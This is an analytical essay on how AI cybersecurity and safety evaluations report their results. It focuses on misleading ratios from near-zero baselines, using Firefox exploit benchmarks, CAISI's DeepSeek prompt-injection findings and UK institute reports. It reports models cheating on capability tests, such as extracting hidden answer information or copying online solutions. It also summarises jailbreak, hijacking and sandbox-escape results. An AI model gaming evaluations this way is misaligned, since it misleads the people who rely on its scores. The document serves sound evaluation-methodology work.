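Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reran the experiment with Mythos Preview and counted 181 working exploits and 29 partial successes. They don't say how many attempts Mythos Preview had, and they say only that Opus 4.6 had "several hundred", so their counts alone aren't enough to compare the models' success rates. Anthropic's system card describes a fixed benchmark based on the experiment, in which each model had 250 trials, five for each of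 50 groups of crashes. The card shows the scores only as charts. According to *Firefox 147*, a summary of the card, Opus 4.6 fully succeeded in 0.8% of trials and Mythos Preview in 72.4%, which works out to 2 and 181 of 250.

Under equal conditions, the ratio is 90.5, but it depends on only two baseline successes. With one more, it would have been 60, and with one fewer, 181. The 95% interval, calculated on a log scale, runs from about 23 to 360. The absolute difference is 71.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 66 to 77 if the trials were independent. Luck can't explain a gap that wide, so the improvement is real, but "90 times" is a nearly meaningless measure of its size.

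The ratio also depends on what counts as success. Anthropic scored each trial 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control and 1 for full success. It also repeated the test without the two flaws the model exploited most often.

| What counts | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 0.8% | 72.4% | 90 | 71.6 points |
| Full or partial success | 15.2% | 84.0% | 5.5 | 68.8 points |
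| Average score | 8.0% | 78.2% | 9.8 | 70.2 points |
| Full success, two flaws removed | about 0% | 4.4% | undefined | about 4.4 points |
| Full or partial success, two flaws removed | 7.6% | 85.2% | 11 | 77.6 points |

Almost every full success in the main test relied on the same two flaws, even when the trial started from a different crash. The 250 trials are therefore strong evidence about whether Mythos Preview could exploit those two flaws, but much weaker evidence about the rest of Firefox. Without those flaws, its rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, which is itself close to zero. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws, four times as many as Opus 4.6, which exploited one unreliably.

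After Anthropic removed the two flaws, the rate of full or partial success for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rose from 4.4% to 12.0%. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic guesses that Sonnet 4.6 had identified the two flaws as the most promising and spent its trials on them, but couldn't finish. If that's right, a score near zero on this test can reflect a bad choice of target as well as a lack of skill.

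Anthropic tested both models on a version of Firefox without some of its defenses, including the sandbox, which confines a compromised web page so that it can't reach the rest of the computer. Ben Asher and colleagues say that these defenses would have been effective against Opus 4.6's two exploits. The 72.4% is therefore not the chance that Mythos Preview could take over a Firefox user's computer. As with the planning step of a biological attack, the ratio of 90 would apply to a whole attack only if both models had the same chance of getting past the sandbox.

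Equal chances are unlikely, though. Carlini and colleagues report that in separate work Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that escaped the sandbox. The ratio for a whole attack could be well above 90, but nobody has published a test that measures it. The Firefox benchmark also leaves out the search for flaws, because Opus 4.6 had already found them.

### Ten successes against none

Carlini and colleagues also ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a program takes in outside data) in about a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale, with full control of the program as the fifth level. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 crashes at the first level, about 100 at the second and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the first and second levels combined and a handful at the third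 and fourth, and it gained full control of ten targets.

At the two lowest levels, Mythos Preview had a little more than twice as many crashes as either older model. At the highest level, the ratio is undefined because the baseline is zero. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally good, there would be a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten successes came from Mythos Preview, so chance is a poor explanation here too. A Bayesian calculation with uniform priors gives a 95% probability that the rate at least tripled, but the data don't support a more exact multiple.

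The absolute success rate is 10 in 7,000, or 0.14%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07% to 0.26%. This rate can understate the agent's ability because the denominator includes entry points with no exploitable flaw. Carlini and colleagues had no way to know how many entry points were exploitable, so they can't say whether ten is a small share of the possible successes or most of them. The low rate also matters less to an attacker who can afford 7,000 runs, since they can try every entry point and use the ten that work. All ten targets had the latest security updates.

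### One pair of models, many ratios

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on two newer benchmarks built by university researchers. The next table combines these with results from Anthropic's own tests. CyberGym requires a model to reproduce known flaws, while the others require it to exploit them.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Ratio | Difference |
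|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 entry points, full control | 0% | 0.14% | undefined | 0.14 points |
| ExploitBench, full success | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 | undefined | 51 points |
| Firefox, full success | 0.8% | 72.4% | 90 | 71.6 points |
| ExploitGym | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 | 10.5 | 15.8 points |
| CyberGym | 67% | 83% | 1.24 | 16 points |

The absolute gain is almost the same on ExploitGym and CyberGym, but the ratio is 10.5 on ExploitGym and 1.24 on CyberGym. The ExploitGym ratio is the best supported of the large ones because its baseline has 15 successes, which puts the interval for the ratio at about 6 to 18. This ratio counts only attacks on the flaw that the task specified. When any route to the target counts, the total is 226 against a baseline of 36, and the ratio drops to 6.3. The ExploitBench scoring is more lenient for both models, since each had six runs per flaw and needed to succeed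 in only one.

Ratios have an advantage on tests where some tasks are impossible. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow full success. If the true share is 65%, the models' success rates on the feasible tasks are 2.6% and 26.9%, and the difference grows from 15.8 to 24.3 percentage points. The ratio stays at 10.5 because impossible tasks lower both rates by the same proportion. When the number of feasible tasks is unknown, a ratio based on enough baseline successes can be more reliable than the difference.

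### Steady ability, sudden ratios

A simple model of test results shows why the ratios are so large at the bottom. It gives each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty, and sets

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

This is the S-shaped logistic curve. The success rate is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The table shows an AI system's success rate on a task of difficulty 5 as its ability rises in equal steps.

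| Ability | Success rate | Ratio to the previous rate | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | | |
| 2 | 4.7% | 7.1 | 4 |
| 4 | 27% | 5.7 | 22 |
| 6 | 73% | 2.7 | 46 |
| 8 | 95% | 1.3 | 22 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 1.04 | 4 |

Raising ability from 0 to 2 multiplies the success rate by seven. The same gain from 5 to 7 takes it from 50% to 88%, which is less than double. When ability is far below the task's difficulty, the success rate is close to exp(ability − difficulty), so each additional unit of ability multiplies it by about 2.7. As ability rises, the success rate grows exponentially from a level too low for an ordinary test to detect, then levels off as it approaches 100%. A sevenfold rise from a near-zero success rate therefore doesn't show that progress has sped up.

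The improvement is also real, because the same gain in ability that adds few percentage points near zero adds 38 points in the middle of the curve. Under this model, every two-unit gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by 7.4, and the natural logarithm of that odds ratio is exactly the gain in ability.

We can check this model against the Mythos results. If the three tests with nonzero baselines all measured one ability in the same units, the logarithm of the odds ratio would be the same on each. It is 5.8 for Firefox, 2.5 for ExploitGym and 0.9 for CyberGym, so a single number for "how much better" clearly doesn't fit all three. The Firefox test probably has a much steeper curve, since an AI model that learns to exploit two particular flaws goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. CyberGym's ceiling may be below 100%, because Epoch AI found that about 5% of its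 tasks have descriptions too vague to solve and suspects that the test is essentially saturated.

Mythos Preview scored 72.4% on the Firefox test, so no later model can improve on that by more than a factor of 1.38. Anthropic said in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on the test, but even a large gain in ability over Mythos Preview would now look small in relative terms.

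### The argument over emergent abilities

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic didn't specifically train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the skill "emerged" from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They mean it was a by-product. Jason Wei and colleagues used the word in a stronger sense in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

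Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. For example, a ten-part answer might count as correct only if every part is correct. A model that gets each part right with independent probability q then gets the whole answer right with probability q¹⁰.

| Each part right | Whole answer right |
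|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |

Accuracy on the parts less than doubles from top to bottom, while accuracy on the whole rises about 360-fold. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored arithmetic answers by how far they were from the correct string of digits, the sudden jumps became smooth improvements. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they used more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic got some of it right.

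Wei replied in a 2023 blog post that people want exactly correct answers on many tasks, so a jump in exact accuracy matters even if another metric rises smoothly. Du, Zeng and colleagues raised a different objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). On some tasks, their models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, and then improved, even when measured with continuous metrics. So the choice of metric explains many jumps, but probably not all.

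The Firefox results allow a partial test of the argument because Anthropic recorded partial successes. Giving credit for them cuts the ratio from 90 to 5.5, as Schaeffer and colleagues would predict, but the difference only falls from 71.6 percentage points to 68.8. The choice of metric therefore explains most of the ratio's size but almost none of the percentage-point increase. Wei's point also applies here, since a partly working exploit doesn't give an attacker control of anything. The all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for someone defending a computer network, even if it measures ability poorly.

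### Capability indices

An index that combines many tests can avoid the floor and ceiling of any single test. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, into a single scale. It used a statistical method from educational testing that estimates models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties together, much as in the logistic model. Because the scale includes easy benchmarks that distinguish between weak models as well as hard ones that distinguish between strong models, a model that scores zero on the hardest benchmark still gets an overall score.

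Epoch AI then drew a straight line through the scores of leading models since early 2025 and measured how far above it each new model was. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months. On that trend, the industry would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026 instead of April. This estimate is far more useful than "90 times", and its wide interval makes the uncertainty clearer.

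Measuring a model's lead in months has its own weaknesses. The lead depends on the slope of the trend, because the same number of points above the trend equals twice as many months if scores usually rise half as fast. It also depends on which version of a model the testers had. An early version of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why some commentators saw no great difference between the two. Some results also didn't fit into the index. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one of the UK government's simulated attacks, in 3 of 10 attempts, but Epoch AI had to leave the result out because it had no average score to go with it.

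The index is also weak evidence about finding flaws. At 21 large organizations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. That baseline was substantial, so chance doesn't explain the increases. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model use to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a major advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them is unclear.

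Anthropic built its own general capability index on the same method, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. It found that capability improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after a turning point as before it, depending on which of three previous models it chose as the turning point. This ratio is also fragile, because it compares two slopes that are each fitted to a few models. Anthropic acknowledges that few of its benchmarks are hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, and that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could raise or lower the model's score.

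### Time horizons and partial credit

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines each task's length as the time a human expert would need, then uses a model's results across all the tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. Because the set includes short tasks, even a weak model succeeds at some, and the estimate doesn't depend on a few lucky successes at the hardest ones.

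In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above that trend.

Steady doubling of a model's time horizon can look like an abrupt jump on a single task. For example, a task might need 16 hours of expert work, and a model's success rate on it might be 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^1.5), where the horizon here is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The exponent is invented for illustration. With a horizon of 1 hour, the success rate is 1.5%. It reaches 11% after two doublings, 50% after four and 89% after six. At 4.7 months per doubling, that rise takes a little over two years. On the Firefox test, a similar rise took one generation of models, and Anthropic's two announcements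 were a month apart. Either that test has an unusually steep curve or progress was faster than the trend, and Epoch AI's index suggests that faster progress is at least part of the explanation.

Time horizons become unreliable when a model completes nearly all the tasks, rather than when it completes almost none. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the upper end of its estimate is very uncertain. To keep the measure usable, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), although it uses up to 100 million elsewhere and finds that recent models keep improving beyond that. The limit makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do. Most of the task times are also expert estimates rather than measurements.

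Cheating is a further problem. METR (2026), a non-profit that estimates time horizons for software tasks, found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden information about the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. AISI reports cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The problem is worst when the baseline is smallest, because a few illegitimate successes are enough to raise a score that would otherwise be near zero.

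Partial credit is the simplest alternative. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the institute reports the average number a model completes. ExploitBench has 16 levels of progress, which a program checks. Partial credit makes an improvement from 5 steps to 15 visible long before a model first completes the whole task.

But some steps are harder than others. On ExploitBench, every model tested could trigger the flaws, only those since Opus 4.6 made any progress beyond that, and just one could reliably get past the next barrier. An average over all 16 levels can hide these barriers, because it rises when a model completes the easy steps more consistently, even if no run completes the step that stops every attack. If testers also publish the share of runs that reach each step, readers can see where the runs end.

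### A low success rate as a warning

People can read too much into a large ratio, but they can also wrongly dismiss a tiny success rate. Ben Asher and colleagues had only two Firefox exploits, but they called it concerning that Opus 4.6 could succeed even in a few cases. They also warned, 32 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that models were unlikely to stay weak at exploiting flaws for very long.

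Two successes prove that a model can do a task, however many times it fails. The two exploits cost about $4,000 in model use, or $2,000 each. If an attacker can check automatically whether an exploit works, failed attempts matter only because they cost money. At a success rate of 0.8%, one success takes 125 attempts on average, and at 72.4% it takes 1.4. The lower rate makes each exploit more expensive for such an attacker, but the cost of model use tends to fall.

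Even a success rate of zero can be a poor guide to how the next model will perform. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defenses than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

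Eleven successes in eleven runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%. The count also excludes unfinished runs, so it would overstate the rate if the model was more likely to be failing in those. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. These caveats don't change the basic finding that the new models almost always broke into a network that no earlier model had broken into. The improvement ratio is undefined because the earlier success rate was zero, but the absolute figures are enough to show the change.

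Was there any warning? Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations on other security tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% | undefined | 100 points |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 2.2 | 32 points |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 4.5 | 49 points |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.0 | 15 points |
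| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 2.3 | 22 points |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol showed no ability on Zero Energy, but it was already succeeding more than a quarter of the time on CyScenarioBench, which also requires a complete attack from start to finish. Scores on that benchmark had been climbing for several generations of models. Epoch AI lists 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5. The jump on Zero Energy was surprising mainly because results on that test had shown no earlier progress.

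A zero can also come from the test's set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on a set of puzzle games tripled once the model could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. The model itself did not change. Testers who find a score near zero on a dangerous task therefore have reason to try better tools and a larger budget before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

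The cases in this section are memorable because the next model succeeded, so they can't show how often a tiny success rate is followed by a large one. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of FrontierCyber's Elite challenges. Opus 4.6's two exploits were better evidence that a later model would succeed than zero exploits would have been. Its 36 partial successes were better evidence still, because a model that often gets partway needs less improvement to finish. Irregular's zero for the Elite challenges doesn't show whether a model is one release away from solving them or nowhere near.

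## How fully do laboratory and government documents report these figures?

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were "12 times more likely" than US models to follow malicious instructions in tests of hijacking (also called prompt injection). In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI multiplied novices' odds of writing a feasible virology protocol by 4.7. Neither CAISI's public summary nor the UK report gives the two rates behind its ratio.

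### Twelve times what?

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested three DeepSeek models and four US models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that R1-0528, which CAISI calls DeepSeek's most secure model, was 12 times as likely as the US models to be hijacked. It doesn't give the two hijacking rates, the number of attempts or a confidence interval. For jailbreaks, it gives both rates: R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests and the US models answered 8%. The ratio is 11.75, almost the same as for hijacking, but readers can also see the gap of 86 percentage points.

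Since DeepSeek's rate can't exceed 100%, a ratio of 12 means the US rate could be anywhere from just above zero to 8.3%.

| US rate | DeepSeek rate | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 96% | 12 | 88 points |
| 4% | 48% | 12 | 44 points |
| 1% | 12% | 12 | 11 points |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 12 | 1.1 points |

Press coverage of the full evaluation makes the last row unlikely. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of hijacking tests, compared with 4% for US models. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, DeepSeek's V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading US model in none. Neither result is for R1-0528, and each covers one kind of attack, so they can't be used to reconstruct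 the 12. But they suggest the gap was probably tens of percentage points, which would be serious for anyone running such an agent.

The words "on average" are also ambiguous. Suppose DeepSeek's agent obeys 40% of malicious instructions on each of two tasks, while the US models obey 2% on one and 10% on the other. The two ratios are 20 and 4, which average 12. But the average rates are 40% and 6%, a ratio of about 6.7. CAISI doesn't say in the summary which calculation it used, or which of the four US models it included in this average.

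The choice of comparison models could change the ratio a lot. If three US models obeyed 1% of the time and a fourth obeyed 9% of the time, their average would be 3%. A DeepSeek rate of 36% would then be 12 times the average, 36 times the rate of the three safer models, and 4 times the rate of the worst. Real differences can be this large. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that leading models "differed sharply" in how many successful attacks participants found. In that competition, the success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference between two US models.

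A ratio measured on one set of attacks may also not hold for another. In earlier hijacking tests, CAISI found that an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more robust than its predecessor against known attacks, but that new attacks written for the updated model succeeded far more often.

CAISI compared the US models with DeepSeek's most secure model, which made the comparison more cautious. The ratio for DeepSeek's other models was presumably higher.

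### What happened to the ratio afterwards

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) and BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* both repeated the "12 times" figure without giving the underlying rates. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, said the figure applied to DeepSeek's "most current" model, but it was for R1-0528, which was older than V3.1.

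MeriTalk also reversed a cost comparison incorrectly. CAISI had found that one US model cost 35% less than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance, but MeriTalk reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more. If the US model costs $65 and DeepSeek's costs $100, DeepSeek's costs 54% more. MeriTalk did include CAISI's warning that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", which NIST left out of the public summary.

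CAISI later dropped the number, writing in its article on the red-teaming competition only that DeepSeek's models "remain more vulnerable" to hijacking than leading US models. That wording avoids the risk of a misleading ratio but gives no indication of how large the gap is.

Another ratio in the summary probably had a baseline near zero. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models echoed "four times as many" inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. Ticong gives V3.1's rates as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the US models, so the ratio is about 2 in English and 4 to 6 in Chinese.

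Daily Security Review reports that there were 190 questions. If each model answered every question once, a US rate of 2% to 3% is four to six responses per model. Comparing 23 such responses in Chinese with 5 from one US model gives a ratio of 4.6, with a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 12. In English, comparing 10 with 5 gives an interval of about 0.7 to 5.7, which includes 1, or no difference. Pooling the US models would narrow both intervals, so the full data may well support the overall finding, but readers can't check this from the summary.

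### "Over 20% more tasks" and downloads up 1,000%

CAISI's summary says the best US model solved "over 20% more tasks" than the best DeepSeek model in software engineering and cybersecurity. This could mean a relative increase or a gap in percentage points. A table in a later CAISI evaluation gives some of the scores, and Ticong gives the range for the software test.

| Test | DeepSeek V3.1 | US models | Relative increase | Difference |
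|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 36.7% | 66.7% | 82% | 30 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 40.0% | 73.5% | 84% | 33.5 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 63% to 67% | 15% to 22% | 8 to 12 points |

"Over 20%" fits the relative increase on the software test, where the gap is at most 12 percentage points, but it greatly understates the gap on the cybersecurity tests. Daily Security Review is more informative because it gives a range of 20% to 80% more problems solved. MeriTalk again reversed the comparison, saying that DeepSeek falls behind by 20%. If one model solves 20% more tasks than another, the second solves only 17% fewer than the first. On Cybench, DeepSeek solved 46% fewer.

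These baselines are far from zero, so the ratios don't depend on a few lucky successes, but small tests still leave some doubt. Cybench has 40 tasks, and if each model tried each task once, the 95% interval for the ratio of 1.84 would be about 1.2 to 2.8. CAISI checked its Cybench transcripts for cheating and found three cases in which GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet. If all three occurred in a single run of the 40 tasks, removing them would lower the ratio to about 1.65. The effect was probably smaller, because CAISI ran the tasks a varying number of times.

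CAISI also reported, without giving a baseline, that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen "nearly 1,000%" since January 2025, to about 11 times their earlier level. Ticong gives the increase as more than 1,000%, but that discrepancy matters much less than the missing baseline. CAISI measured the growth from around the time DeepSeek became famous for R1, which it released that January.

The company with the largest percentage increase also may not have gained the most downloads. According to *US government report paints Chinese AI models a security risk*, downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models rose by 135% over the same period. If DeepSeek had started at 10 million downloads and Qwen at 100 million, DeepSeek would have gained 100 million and Qwen 135 million.

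CAISI compared first-month downloads in its evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads as R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, so people downloaded gpt-oss more than twice as often as R1. This comparison also gives only ratios, but it covers the same length of time for each model, so it is a better measure of their relative popularity than growth since January.

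One usage figure in the press coverage includes an absolute number. Ticong reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. This was about 25% more than a US open-weight model received in its first month. From these two figures, readers can calculate that the US model received about 78 million.

### The UK's Frontier AI Trends Report

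The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarizes two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. In one study, people without expertise used either AI or only the internet to write protocols for recovering a virus. The report says the AI group had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. It doesn't give the success rate or number of participants for either group.

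The 4.7 is an odds ratio, so it does not necessarily mean "almost five times more likely". The next table converts it to a risk ratio for several possible baselines. The last column shows how many attempts each group would need for the interval to be as narrow as 2.8 to 7.9, assuming a 95% interval from a simple comparison of two groups of equal size.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Difference | Attempts per group |
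|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 | 3.5 points | about 1,800 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 | 24 points | about 220 |
| 30% | 67% | 2.2 | 37 points | about 130 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 | 32 points | about 160 |

"Almost five times more likely" would be right only if the baseline were around 1%, and then the study would have needed thousands of attempts. The baseline was probably much higher, which would put the risk ratio well below 4.7 and make the absolute gain large. Under the same assumptions, there were at least 15 successes without AI, so the ratio didn't depend on just a few people. These calculations don't apply if the institute adjusted its result with a more complex statistical model, and they would have been unnecessary if it had reported the two success rates.

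The institute reports progress on software tasks more clearly. In late 2023 the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on tasks that take a human at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. The increase is more than 35 percentage points and more than eightfold. It could be fortyfold if the baseline was 1%, so the institute was right not to calculate a multiple from these limits. It generally ran each task ten times, but it doesn't say how many of those tasks took a human at least an hour.

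The report's summary is sometimes less exact than its body. The summary says that success on self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In the body, the figures are less than 5% and more than 60%, and they cover only 11 of the 20 tests in the institute's set. For apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, the summary compares today's 50% with just over 10% in early 2024, while the body compares it with less than 9% in late 2023. Both comparisons can be correct, but the increase is a little under fivefold from the 2024 baseline and more than 5.5-fold from the 2023 one.

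The report's largest multiple is a 40-fold increase in the expert effort needed to jailbreak a model. The UK AI Security Institute gives both times, 10 minutes for one system and over 7 hours for another released six months later. The ratio depends heavily on the 10-minute figure, which comes from a single attack using a weakness that was already public. If the expert had taken 20 minutes to find that weakness, the ratio would have been about 21, though the difference would still have been nearly 7 hours. The institute also warns that progress can look rapid or slight depending on which systems and types of misuse a tester chooses.

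Its comparisons with experts show that a relative figure can be clear when the baseline is also reported. It says that models exceed people with doctorates by up to 60% on open-ended biology questions and by almost 90% on laboratory troubleshooting. It also gives the experts' scores, 38% on the biology questions and 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions, so readers can calculate that the models scored about 61% and 84%. The 90% must be a relative figure, because adding 90 percentage points to 44% would give a score above 100%.

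The report doesn't always specify whether an increase is relative or in percentage points. For example, better software around a model gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate" on SWE-bench, which could mean either. Elsewhere, the institute states a similar improvement on cybersecurity tasks unambiguously, as nearly 10 percentage points.

### Fuller reporting in 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another Chinese open-weight model in far more detail than the DeepSeek summary. It gives standard errors for nearly all capability scores and the size of most benchmarks, such as 285 challenges in CTF-Archive. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% ± 0.9 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% ± 1.1. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that results through the developer's service may differ. It turned off the US models' system-level safeguards for the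 capability tests but left them on for the security tests.

The hijacking results are clearer than those in the DeepSeek summary. CAISI counted an agent as hijacked if it completed the attacker's task even partly. For each model, it selected the most effective of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios, then measured that attack on another, so a lucky result in the final test couldn't affect the choice. The attack on GLM-5.2 had a success rate of zero, but CAISI doesn't say how many scenarios it used, only that there were four attacker tasks and three ways of delivering the attack. If it tested each of the 12 combinations once, the true rate could be as high as 22%. With 100 tests of each, the limit would be about 0.25%. CAISI also tried attacks that an automated system adapted to the model.

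Some of the standard errors share the Wald interval's weakness of shrinking to zero when every answer is correct. GPT-5.5's score on a 30-question mathematics test appears as 100.0% ± 0.0, but by the rule of three, 30 correct answers to 30 independent questions are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

Two other CAISI reports from 2026 use scores that still allow comparison when a baseline is near zero. CAISI gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a combined rating of 800 ± 28, compared with 1260 ± 28 for GPT-5.5. On this scale, 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of solving a task, so a 460-point gap is an odds ratio of about 14. CAISI also reports the individual benchmark scores, which readers need because the gap on a single benchmark can be much smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, the two models scored 74% and 81%, an odds ratio of only 1.5.

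The other report, which CAISI wrote with the UK institute, says that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack, while the best US models reached step 28.5. These figures make the gap clear without a ratio. The report also gives 95% confidence intervals for its ExploitBench results.

### Ten documents compared

The next table covers ten prominent publications from 2025 and 2026. They were chosen rather than sampled, and none is from Google DeepMind, so they can't show how often laboratories or governments report fully. Their relative figures attracted attention, so their reporting is probably less complete than that of typical documents. The interval column shows whether a reader can find or calculate an interval for the result.

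| Document and result | Baseline rate | Counts | Interval | Test conditions and representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST on DeepSeek, hijacking 12 times as likely | No | No | No | Names the models and says the environment was simulated |
| UK AI Security Institute, 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol | No | No | Yes | Describes the comparison group and scoring, and warns that tests miss some real-world factors |
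| CAISI on GLM-5.2, capability scores | Yes | Mostly | Yes, from standard errors | Describes servers, settings and safeguards |
| OpenAI on covert actions, down about thirtyfold | Yes | No | No | Describes the tests and adds one that resembles ordinary use |
| OpenAI on sensitive conversations, down 65% to 80% | Only for separate tests | Only for separate tests | Only for separate tests | Says the tests are harder than average traffic |
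| OpenAI on context, safe responses "improved by 50%" | No | No | No | Says the tests are challenging |
| Anthropic on its first classifiers, jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adds a public demonstration with human attackers |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, 2.53 times the score | Yes | Yes, 8 to 10 people per group | Only by guessing what "±" means | Describes the task but not the marking scheme |
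| Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, prompt injection at 0.1% | Yes | Only for the new model | Only for the new model | Explains which attacks and models it included |
| Anthropic's posts on Firefox, from 2 exploits to 181 | Successes only | Baseline attempts only as "several hundred" | No | Says that some browser defenses were off |

The documents omit counts more often than rates, and this matters most when a rate is close to zero. Anthropic's 2025 post on classifiers and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 come closest to reporting everything readers need. The Fable 5.1 card usefully reports a count of only five successes.

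The omissions are inconsistent even within a single document. CAISI gave both rates for jailbreaks but neither for hijacking, in adjacent paragraphs. OpenAI's post on sensitive conversations is just as uneven.

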